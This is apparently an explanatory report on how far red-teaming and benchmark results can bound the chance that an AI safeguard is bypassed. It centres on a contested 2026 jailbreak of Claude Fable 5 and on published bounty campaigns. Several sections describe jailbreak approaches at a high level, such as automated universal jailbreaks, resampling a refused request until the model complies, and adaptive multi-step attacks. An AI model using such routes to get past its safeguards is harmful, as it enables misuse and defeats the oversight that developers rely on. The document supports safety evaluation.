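In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The legal basis for the order included a rule on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, Cyber Security News reports. Just Security's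 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the order public.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by raising the alarm. Its spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company about security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it doesn't share the details. The spokesperson didn't say how serious Amazon thought the bypass was.

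Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed the safeguard but denied that they had obtained anything dangerous. In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. It also argued that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

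Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, she thought the results could help attackers but were vital to defenders. She also argued that any attempt to fix the weakness would make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work.

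The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick's announcement referred to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

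By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which partly supports Moussouris's warning. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### What the clean red-team result had ruled out

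A bypass found within three days of launch is compatible with thousands of hours of red teaming that found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets such requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. If that is right, Amazon's finding doesn't contradict the red-team result, which counted only universal jailbreaks. The finding may not even qualify as a bypass if the definition requires harmful help.

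If the workaround opened up the model's full cyber abilities, it was a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, and the red teams missed it. The public evidence suggests it did not. Weaker models reproduced the results, and Moussouris's account of Amazon's report describes nothing so broad. But Anthropic ran the comparisons with weaker models itself and chose the reviewer. The officials who told the press it was more serious were anonymous and gave no technical details that an outsider could check.

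After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A single label such as "narrow" doesn't capture how differently Amazon's bypass would score on these criteria. The bypass would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on the last because the press described it within days.

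Before a campaign, red-team organisers could use such a scale to decide which scores will count as a bypass. Afterwards, they could publish a separate count for each class of jailbreak. For Fable 5, those counts would have shown whether testers had found many minor jailbreaks before launch. Officials could then have judged whether Amazon's report described a new kind of failure or one Anthropic already knew about.

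## How many trials would a low bound need, and how many do red teams run?

A red team can run the zero-failure formula backwards. It chooses the bypass probability p that it wants to rule out, then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, the number of trials that must all end without a bypass:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 clean trials. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, so a target ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

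| Bypass probability to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence with one bypass allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |

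The last column applies to a team that plans the larger number from the start. A team that runs 299 trials, finds a bypass and then extends the test has two chances to pass, so its confidence is below 95%.

To have a good chance of proving a low bound, a developer needs a safeguard much better than the bound. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a bypass, and a safeguard with a bypass probability of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of achieving that. To have a 90% chance, it would need a bypass probability of about one in 28,000, which is 28 times lower than the bound.

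The table applies to any unit of trial, but the time and money needed depend heavily on the unit. A developer would need 29 independent campaigns without a bypass to show that a whole campaign has less than a 10% chance of success. If each were as large as the one against the safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would take about 50,000 hours in total, or a year's work for 29 people. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic's bounty programme for an earlier prototype paid out $95,000, so 29 programmes like it would cost about $2.8 million in payouts alone.

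### From one attempt to a million

Suppose attackers will make a million attempts while a model is in use, and the developer wants the chance of one or more bypasses to stay below 1%. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one bypass is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000. To keep that below 1%, p must be below 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000), or about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million trials with no bypass.

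For a 1% risk, the red team needs about 300 times as many clean trials as attackers will make attempts, however many that is. At the Sonnet 4.5 campaign's pace of 114 attempts an hour, 300 million trials would take 1,500 people a year. Accepting a 10% chance of a bypass would still require about 28 million clean trials, and accepting a 50% chance would require about 4.3 million.

In a real campaign of 198,000 attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard, no attack answered all eight questions. The same calculation lets us bound the chance of such an attack below 1% for only about 660 further attempts of the same kind.

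A developer may not need a bypass probability as low as one in 100 million if it can catch attackers early, because fewer attempts would reach the safeguard and a successful method would work for less time. Anthropic says it aimed to make universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 very expensive to produce, and relied on monitoring to detect and shut down any that succeeded. But a developer that relies on monitoring would have to measure how often it catches attackers, and a red-teaming campaign that finds no bypass gives no information about that.

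### How much testing developers have published

Anthropic received 800 applications for a two-month bounty programme to test the prototype of its classifiers, and invited 405 people. The often-quoted figure of 183 participants is an estimate of how many were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that interval. They warn that self-reporting may have inflated the estimate.

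Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, but none answered all ten. The 95% upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is one per 1,600 hours using the mean estimate of hours, and one per 1,100 or one per 2,500 using the ends of that estimate's interval. If the 183 people all worked separately, the 95% upper bound on each person's chance of success is 1.6%.

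One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because they traced it to a fault in the deployment, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Leaving it out is reasonable for judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have benefited from the fault. If the report counts as a bypass of the whole system, the bound rises to one per 1,000 hours.

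In February 2025, Anthropic put an updated version of the safeguard online for a week and let anyone attack it. The eight questions were about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

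If people worked evenly through the week, the first five days contained about 2,640 hours without a success, which would have given a bound of one success per 880 hours. At that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours would have produced 1.2 successes on average. One universal jailbreak is consistent with this, but four participants answered every question, and the chance of four or more successes would be only about 3%. The safeguard had not become weaker, because the classifiers stayed the same all week. Participants may have improved with practice, and the cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn in more determined ones.

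Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems, including a classifier that evaluates each answer together with its question. In 226,000 attempts on that classifier, red teamers found one attack that got answers to every question, and it took 100 hours to discover.

The published figures for Claude Fable 5 concern cyberattacks, not weapons. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use.

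The table below gives 95% upper bounds for universal jailbreaks, using each campaign's own criterion. A dash means the count is missing or no bound follows from it.

| Campaign | Hours | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks found | Bound per hour | Bound per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 4,720 | – | 0 | 1 in 1,600 | – |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 3,700 | 300,000 chats | 1 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 63,000 |
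| Previous-generation classifiers | – | 695,000 | 4 | – | 1 in 76,000 |
| Classifier reading question and answer together | – | 226,000 | 1 | – | 1 in 48,000 |
| Two-stage classifiers | – | 569,000 | 0 | – | 1 in 190,000 |
| Production system on Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | 198,000 | 0 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Fable 5 public bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33,000 |

The bound per attempt is lower for the previous-generation classifiers than for the production system, even though red teamers found four universal jailbreaks in the older system and none in the newer one. This is because they made three and a half times as many attempts on the older system. The production system may well be stronger, but red teamers made too few attempts on it for the bound to show that.

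None of these campaigns comes close to the number of attempts in the bottom row of the first table. Cunningham and colleagues' four campaigns add up to about 1.69 million attempts. Even if red teamers had made all of those attempts against one safeguard and every one had failed, the bound would have been one in 560,000.

### The Fable 5 tests and an hour of expert time

The other Fable 5 tests that SC Media reported varied widely in size. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions and found no jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% per submission. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model placed behind Fable's safeguards. By the same formula, such an attack could still succeed as often as once every seven hours. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques without success, which gives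 an upper bound of 9.5% per technique.

Anthropic's internal automated attacks, which could go back and retry after a block, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the tasks attempted were mostly simple and that it has seen no successful attacks on more realistic ones. Calculating an upper bound on the success rate for the realistic tasks requires the number of attempts, which SC Media doesn't give.

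UK AISI tested the final version and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within about two days, it had extended the method to harmful tasks with several steps, but it did not complete any long task from start to finish. The public bounty had found two task-specific jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, a tester would have about a 1% chance of finding one in five hours.

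UK AISI cautions that its results were interim and that the time it took does not measure how robust Fable's safeguards are relative to others. Its jailbreak may also have differed in kind from the two in the bounty, and several people may have worked on it at once. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an hour of UK AISI's work was worth many hours of a typical bounty participant's. The thousands of hours that Anthropic reports for all the Fable tests together are therefore hard to interpret, because that total counts every hour equally, regardless of who worked it.

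Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, its published account of the model's test results, concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The public bounty alone doesn't establish that, because it only bounds the rate at no more than one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. At that rate, a team of ten with similar skills would find one in about a week, on average. The conclusion has to rest on the whole set of tests, including those by more skilled people.

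The results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are harder to put into the formula. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but gives no number of attempts or hours. Pooling the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to get a larger n would combine counts of different events, because the criterion changed from "universal" to "critical severity". Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of what UK AISI obtained from Fable 5 with a jailbreak might not need one in the newer model.

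### Eight benchmarks against the same table

Developers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts. Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used benchmarks with the number of trials that different claims require. All but XSTest, which has 250 prompts, have at least the 299 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The largest, a Chinese-language part of SafetyBench, has 2,100.

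A model with a harm rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%. For StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, the chance at 0.1% would be 73%.

This audit uses only the length of each benchmark, and Kaur assumes the harm rates. Two of the eight benchmarks aren't designed to elicit harmful help. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the longest of the eight, is a multiple-choice test, so it provides little evidence about misuse.

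Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,680 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, they would detect it about 23% of the time. A benchmark long enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% can therefore be much too short to show that a new version has halved that rate.

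Prompts written from a common template reduce the effective sample size further. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If AdvBench had that structure, its 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% bound. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for exact work.

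### How far 520 clean prompts should change someone's mind

An upper bound gives the rates that a clean result rules out, but not how strongly the result favours one rate over another. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. She compares a suspected harm rate p with half that rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

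A ratio near 1 means the result is about equally probable under both rates, so it barely distinguishes them. The table shows how 520 prompts with no bypass change the beliefs of someone who initially gives each rate a 50% chance.

| Suspected harm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the suspected rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 21.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 43.5% |
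| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49.3% |

For a suspected rate of 1%, the clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14, which is strong evidence, but for 0.1% the factor is only 1.3. Cutting the odds tenfold would take 458 prompts for a suspected rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and about 46,000 for 0.01%.

Using half the suspected rate as the alternative may seem arbitrary, and the choice matters at 1%. A clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 14 if the alternative is half that rate, but by a factor of 177 if the alternative is a hundredth of it. At 0.1%, the same change raises the factor only from 1.3 to 1.7, because a clean run is too likely at that rate to be strong evidence against it, whatever the alternative.

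Kaur also finds that, on her measure, a clean benchmark can provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure when the suspected rate is 1%. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful responses to 520 prompts.

For very rare harms, she argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She assumes that developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Finding no failures in that many trials cannot halve the odds that a suspected rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 is the true one. Several of Anthropic's campaigns made well over 100,000 attempts, though many were not independent.

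Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec, a security company. Readers can check its algebra with a calculator. An earlier version gave 298 prompts for the 1% target, which leaves a 5.004% chance of a clean run, and the later version corrected the number to 299. The assumed harm rates are harder to check because, as Kaur acknowledges, few published estimates exist for the most advanced models.

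### The precedent from aircraft software

Engineers who build aircraft software faced the same problem decades earlier. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures of a flight-critical system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show that software meets this requirement. By the rule of three, showing it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

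They also rejected the practice of having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together, and multiplying their small failure probabilities to get a tiny one. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do, at such low failure rates, would again take an impossible amount of testing. A developer that multiplies the bypass probabilities of a classifier, refusal training and account bans also assumes that these safeguards fail independently.

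Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if someone starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate, a period without failure gives only about even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. Applied to Anthropic's public demonstration, this reasoning would have given a 29% chance of a success in the last two days after five days without one.

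Aviation authorities kept the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft systems but did not ask developers to measure a failure rate for the software. The industry standard DO-178B, which came out shortly before the two papers, sets requirements for how developers specify, review and test their code. The requirements are strictest where a failure could be catastrophic. The standard's 2011 successor, DO-178C, takes the same approach. Regulators have reason to be more confident in software developed this way, but they can't determine from compliance alone how low its failure rate is.

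AI developers would find this harder to copy because they have no comparable record of which development practices lead to safeguards that hold. Aircraft engineers can also base their tests on the conditions an aircraft will meet in service, whereas the conditions a safeguard meets depend on attackers, who can change their methods when one fails.

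## Does a safeguard have a fixed bypass probability per attempt?

The zero-failure bound treats p, the probability that an attempt bypasses the safeguard, as fixed, like the bias of a coin. But an attacker who has failed a hundred times knows a hundred things that don't work, and may have some idea why. Whether the safeguard has a single p depends on how much this knowledge changes the attacker's chance of success on the next attempt.

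### When the order of attempts doesn't matter

A single bypass probability p makes sense if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. Statisticians call such attempts exchangeable, meaning that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of bypasses are equally probable. For example, if 1,000 attempts produce one bypass, it must be as likely to occur on attempt 100 as on attempt 900.

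The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this condition is enough. Suppose someone regards the attempts as exchangeable, however many there are. Then their expectations match those of a person who believes that the safeguard has a fixed but unknown p, that the attempts are independent once p is given, and that some values of p are more plausible than others. If F is the distribution that describes how plausible each value is, then

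probability of no bypass in n attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^n dF(p)

This is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, weighted by their plausibility. In the long run, the share of attempts that succeed approaches p. The theorem doesn't determine F, so choosing it is a question about priors.

When attempts are exchangeable, the outcome of one can still be evidence about the others. Suppose an observer thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. The observer then gives the first attempt a 5% chance of success, but after 20 failures gives the next attempt only a 1.1% chance. The estimate falls because the observer has learned about p, which has stayed the same. When the attacker learns, the chance of success itself changes, and the order of the attempts matters.

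### Two safeguards with the same clean record

Two hypothetical safeguards have each withstood 1,000 attempts. Every attempt on safeguard A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Safeguard B faces an attacker who learns, so the chance of success starts at 1 in 5 million and rises by another 1 in 5 million with each attempt, reaching 1 in 5,000 on the thousandth. Both safeguards had a 90.5% chance of withstanding all 1,000 attempts.

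| Attempts | Chance of a bypass, safeguard A (constant) | Chance of a bypass, safeguard B (rising) |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Next 1,000, after a clean first 1,000 | 9.5% | 26% |
| Next 9,000, after a clean first 1,000 | 59% | over 99.99% |

The rule of three gives both safeguards an upper bound of 0.3%, which is correct for both as a limit on the average chance of a bypass over the first 1,000 attempts. The bound stays correct for safeguard A however many attempts are made, but safeguard B's chance per attempt rises above 0.3% after attempt 15,000.

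The team can't tell from 1,000 failures which of the two safeguards it was testing, because the failures look the same in any order. A trend can be seen only if some attempts succeed. In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, for example, all four participants who answered every question did so in the last two of the seven days.

The chance of a bypass per attempt can also fall over time. If attackers try their best ideas first, their later ones will be less promising, so finding no bypass in the first 1,000 attempts is stronger evidence about the next 1,000 than the formula implies.

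How fast the chance of a bypass rises with more attempts depends on how much progress the attacker keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models this for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps in a fixed order, and the model also fits a bypass that requires several steps. Suppose a bypass takes four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, the chance of finishing within 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 100,000. If the attacker keeps each completed step, the chance is 1.8% within 100 attempts, so a red team that stopped there would very probably have found nothing. The chance rises to 14% within 200 attempts and 99% within 1,000.

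The same test results can therefore support very different claims. In one of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' examples, a team tests each of four steps ten times without a success. If a failure erases all progress, the team can conclude with 97.5% confidence that an agent making up to 169 attempts has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress, the team can conclude this for only up to ten attempts.

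### Where the randomness comes from

Many safeguards have little or no randomness of their own. For example, a classifier that scores a text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold will normally treat the same text the same way every time. Resending a blocked prompt 1,000 times therefore adds 1,000 failed bypass attempts to the results without adding new information.

For such a safeguard, each input either gets through or doesn't, so the probability of a bypass depends on who attacks and what they try. Suppose an attacker can choose from a million prompts, 100 of which would get through. Someone who picks at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance with each prompt, while someone who has read about one of the 100 can succeed against the same safeguard on the first try.

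*BEAVER* (2025), a paper on a tool for verifying language models, uses this reasoning explicitly. The tool's check of each prompt is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which prompts the tester draws. If the tester draws them independently from a stated distribution, the number of risky prompts in the sample follows a binomial distribution, and the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson interval to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

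Language models themselves usually answer somewhat randomly, because they sample each word from several likely ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), testers sent harmful requests repeatedly without changing them. An automated grader judged that half of the requests eventually drew a harmful answer, an informal manual review put the figure at 42%, and a grader that looked only for refusal phrases put it at 100%. The study doesn't establish how many of the successes gained by repetition reflect a real chance of harmful help and how many are incoherent answers that the grader misjudged. Still, a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer when the same request is repeated, and for that request a bypass probability per attempt does exist.

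A system that combines the two has both kinds of uncertainty. If a deterministic classifier blocks an input, retrying that input is useless. If the classifier lets it through, the attacker may be able to resubmit it until the model complies.

### The best case for a fixed p

A fixed p exists once someone specifies a distribution of attackers or prompts and draws from it at random. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a framework, C3LLM, that does this for whole conversations. It starts with a graph whose points are prompts and whose lines connect prompts with related meanings. A path through the graph is a plausible conversation. The tester draws many conversations, runs them on the model, and has a second model judge whether any response is catastrophic. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response.

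The framework has three levels of attacker. The weakest picks prompts independently, and the next follows connected prompts through the graph. The strongest picks each prompt based on earlier moves, to imitate someone who steers a conversation toward a harmful answer. This shows that p can stay fixed even when the attacker learns within a conversation, as long as the tester sets the learning rule in advance, counts each conversation as one trial, and carries nothing over to the next. The order of the conversations then makes no difference.

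Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign applied C3LLM to several leading models. For cybercrime, the lower bound on risk for DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 70% under one of the distributions. Amazon's Nova Premier had consistently low risk, largely because its built-in guardrails often blocked potentially unsafe content. These results can be compared fairly because they cover the same populations of conversations, unlike results from two bounty programmes.

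Other projects take the same approach. With *Lumos* (2025), a tester writes the distribution as a short program, and the software draws independent samples from it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. Its first listed assumption is that the malicious examples are independent draws from one distribution.

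These bounds are as sound as those a factory gets by sampling its own products. A developer can repeat the test after a change to see whether p is different, and an outsider who doubts the result can rerun the test. But the bounds apply only to attempts drawn from the chosen distribution, and attackers have no reason to draw from it.

### From the tested attackers to the real ones

To apply a clean result to real attackers, someone has to assume a link between what they try and what the testers tried. The simplest link is a cap on how much more often real attackers use any kind of prompt than the testers did. If the cap is c, then

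bypass probability for real attackers ≤ c × bypass probability in the test

This holds because each kind of prompt that gets through adds at most c times as much to the real bypass rate as to the tested one. Suppose 1,000 trials with no bypass give a bound of 0.3% on the tested rate. If real attackers use no kind of prompt more than ten times as often as the testers did, the bound on the real rate is 3%. If they use a method that no tester would have tried, c is infinite and there is no bound. Even if only 5% of real attempts come from outside the tested distribution and the other 95% match it, the overall bound is about 5.3%, nearly all of it from the untested attempts, since every one of them could succeed.

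Several differences between red teamers and real attackers suggest that c is large. Red teamers work for a limited time on target questions chosen by the organisers, often with free access. Real attackers may be less skilled on average, but they can copy one another's methods and keep trying for as long as they like. For example, outside experts found the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers that its bounty programme had missed. Extrapolating from the average red teamer to the world's most skilled attacker also requires an assumption about how widely skill varies.

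Kaur compares the problem to surrogate endpoints in medicine, where a trial measures something convenient, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. Blood pressure supports a claim about strokes only if it predicts them in the patients who will take the drug. She thinks the most important open question for her results on clean benchmarks is how adaptive attacks affect rare harms.

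Adaptation creates a second gap between the test and the real world, even when both involve the same people. In the model by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, attackers can remember and change strategy, and p can vary. Their bound requires only that, whatever attempts came before, the next attempt's chance of success is no higher than the probability measured in the test. They call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it.

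A ceiling on the average is not enough, as a variation on their example shows. Suppose a harmful task has two steps, and 1% of attackers know a method that works on both, while the rest can't pass either. If testers try each step with newly chosen attackers, they will measure a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both steps, but the true chance is 1 in 100, because any attacker who passes the first step is certain to pass the second.

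Developers can narrow these gaps by having someone attack the actual defence rather than run a fixed list of prompts. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) argues that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows little until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence. Its own defence stopped 94% of a fixed set, and did only modestly worse against attackers driven by a different model and built to break it. Separately from this measured result, the paper proves that no wording can give the model the power to authorise certain actions, because the system's design withholds it. None of 12 attempts obtained that power. On their own, 12 clean trials would leave an upper bound of 22% on the bypass probability. The proof supports a much stronger claim, which would hold even for attackers nobody had thought of. No such proof exists for a classifier that has to recognise harmful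 requests by their content.

### What repeated attempts show

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated automated attacks on models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, using 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the data fitted a constant chance of success per attempt, meaning that the probability that every attempt had failed shrank by the same factor with each new attempt. But this chance varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and for most of the models it was very small on many prompts. The average success rate over all the prompts therefore grew much more slowly than it would have if every prompt had the same p.

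For example, suppose half of the prompts have a 10% chance of a bypass per attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance, for an average of 5.05%. If every prompt had that average chance, only 0.6% of them would produce no bypass in 100 attempts. With the two groups, about 45% produce none, and nearly all of those are prompts with the 0.1% chance.

Whether the average is still useful depends on what the attacker wants. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, distinguish an attacker who switches to a random harmful question at each attempt from one who keeps asking the same question. In the simplified case, the first has a constant 5.05% chance per attempt and is 99.4% likely to get at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. The second needs one particular answer and has only a 55% chance of getting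 it in 100 attempts. Someone planning a weapon is more like the second attacker.

To predict success over many attempts, Feng and colleagues assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Attempts on the same prompt are independent given that prompt's chance, so de Finetti's picture applies to each prompt separately. The share of prompts that survive N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a smaller α means that more prompts have chances close to zero. For example, if 40% of prompts have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

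Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model with three kinds of attack. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the share of prompts for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Assuming that each prompt's true success rate equaled its observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, partly because this simpler method treats every prompt with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In one case, the simpler method predicted that attacks would succeed on 77% of prompts, and the Beta method predicted 89%. The actual figure was 93%.

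This kind of extrapolation requires some successful bypasses. If every attempt has failed, the best-fitting Beta distribution puts every prompt's chance of success at zero and predicts no bypass at any number of attempts, which repeats the mistake of reading 0% as the true rate. Feng and colleagues warn that, even with some successes, their fitted values may change with a different set of questions or attacks.

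The shape of the curve is also in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues for a distribution with fewer extremely hard prompts than the Beta implies. It fits both distributions to results from two small Qwen models, using 100 random variations of each prompt and 300 responses to each variation, then predicts the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000 variations with one response to each. The proposed distribution's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta. On one of the two models, the distributions differed in accuracy only beyond about 300 variations.

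Under the stricter of Biroli's grading schemes, every attempt failed on up to 43 of the 400 prompts. These prompts may be unbreakable by this kind of attack, or just very hard to break. If a prompt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, 10,000 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest adding to the model a group of prompts whose chance is exactly zero, for instance because a filter always blocks them. The success rate then levels off below 100% as attempts increase. The size of that group is hard to estimate because, as with red teaming that finds no bypass, zero successes are consistent with both a zero chance and a very small one.

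The number of surviving prompts also depends on the grader. Biroli's more lenient grader flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, and the stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a human review of one model's responses, 14% of those flagged by the lenient grader were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter one. His results cover open-weight models of modest size, and he says that his theory doesn't describe attacks that build on earlier failures. A fixed chance per attempt looks like a good description of independent repeats of one method on one prompt, where the attacker learns nothing from each failure.

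### When the method changes

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in 2026 an automated method produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. Only one human-led attack had fully succeeded in over 3,700 hours of earlier red teaming. The jailbreak also worked on questions that the method had not used during its search, so the attacker's next query had a far better chance of success than any query before it. A rate of one success in 660,000 queries would therefore greatly understate that chance.

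AISI spent months developing the method, using accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that Anthropic had designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers. Those conditions limit how many people could do the same, but the success rate still changes abruptly once an attacker has the method. Without it, an attacker's chance of success in a given week might be close to zero, while for an attacker who has it and can avoid a ban, the main obstacle is the cost of a few hundred dollars.

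Safeguard B's bypass probability rose by the same small amount with every attempt, so a long enough test would have revealed the trend. A new method can raise the probability in a single step, without an earlier trend. A safeguard can also go months without being bypassed, then be bypassed in a way that was possible all along.

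## How much does the Bayesian answer depend on the prior?

Calculating how likely it is that a safeguard is weak requires a prior for the bypass probability p, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when red teaming finds no bypass. Two people who both start with a 7% belief that no bypass exists can see the same 100 failed attempts and end up with beliefs of 88% and 7%, because they spread the remaining 93% differently over the nonzero values of p.

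The calculations below assume independent attempts with a fixed p.

### How a clean run changes a Beta prior

Statisticians often express a prior for p as a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues used this family of curves to describe how p varies between prompts. Here it describes one person's uncertainty about a single p. The density of a Beta(a, b) distribution is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)
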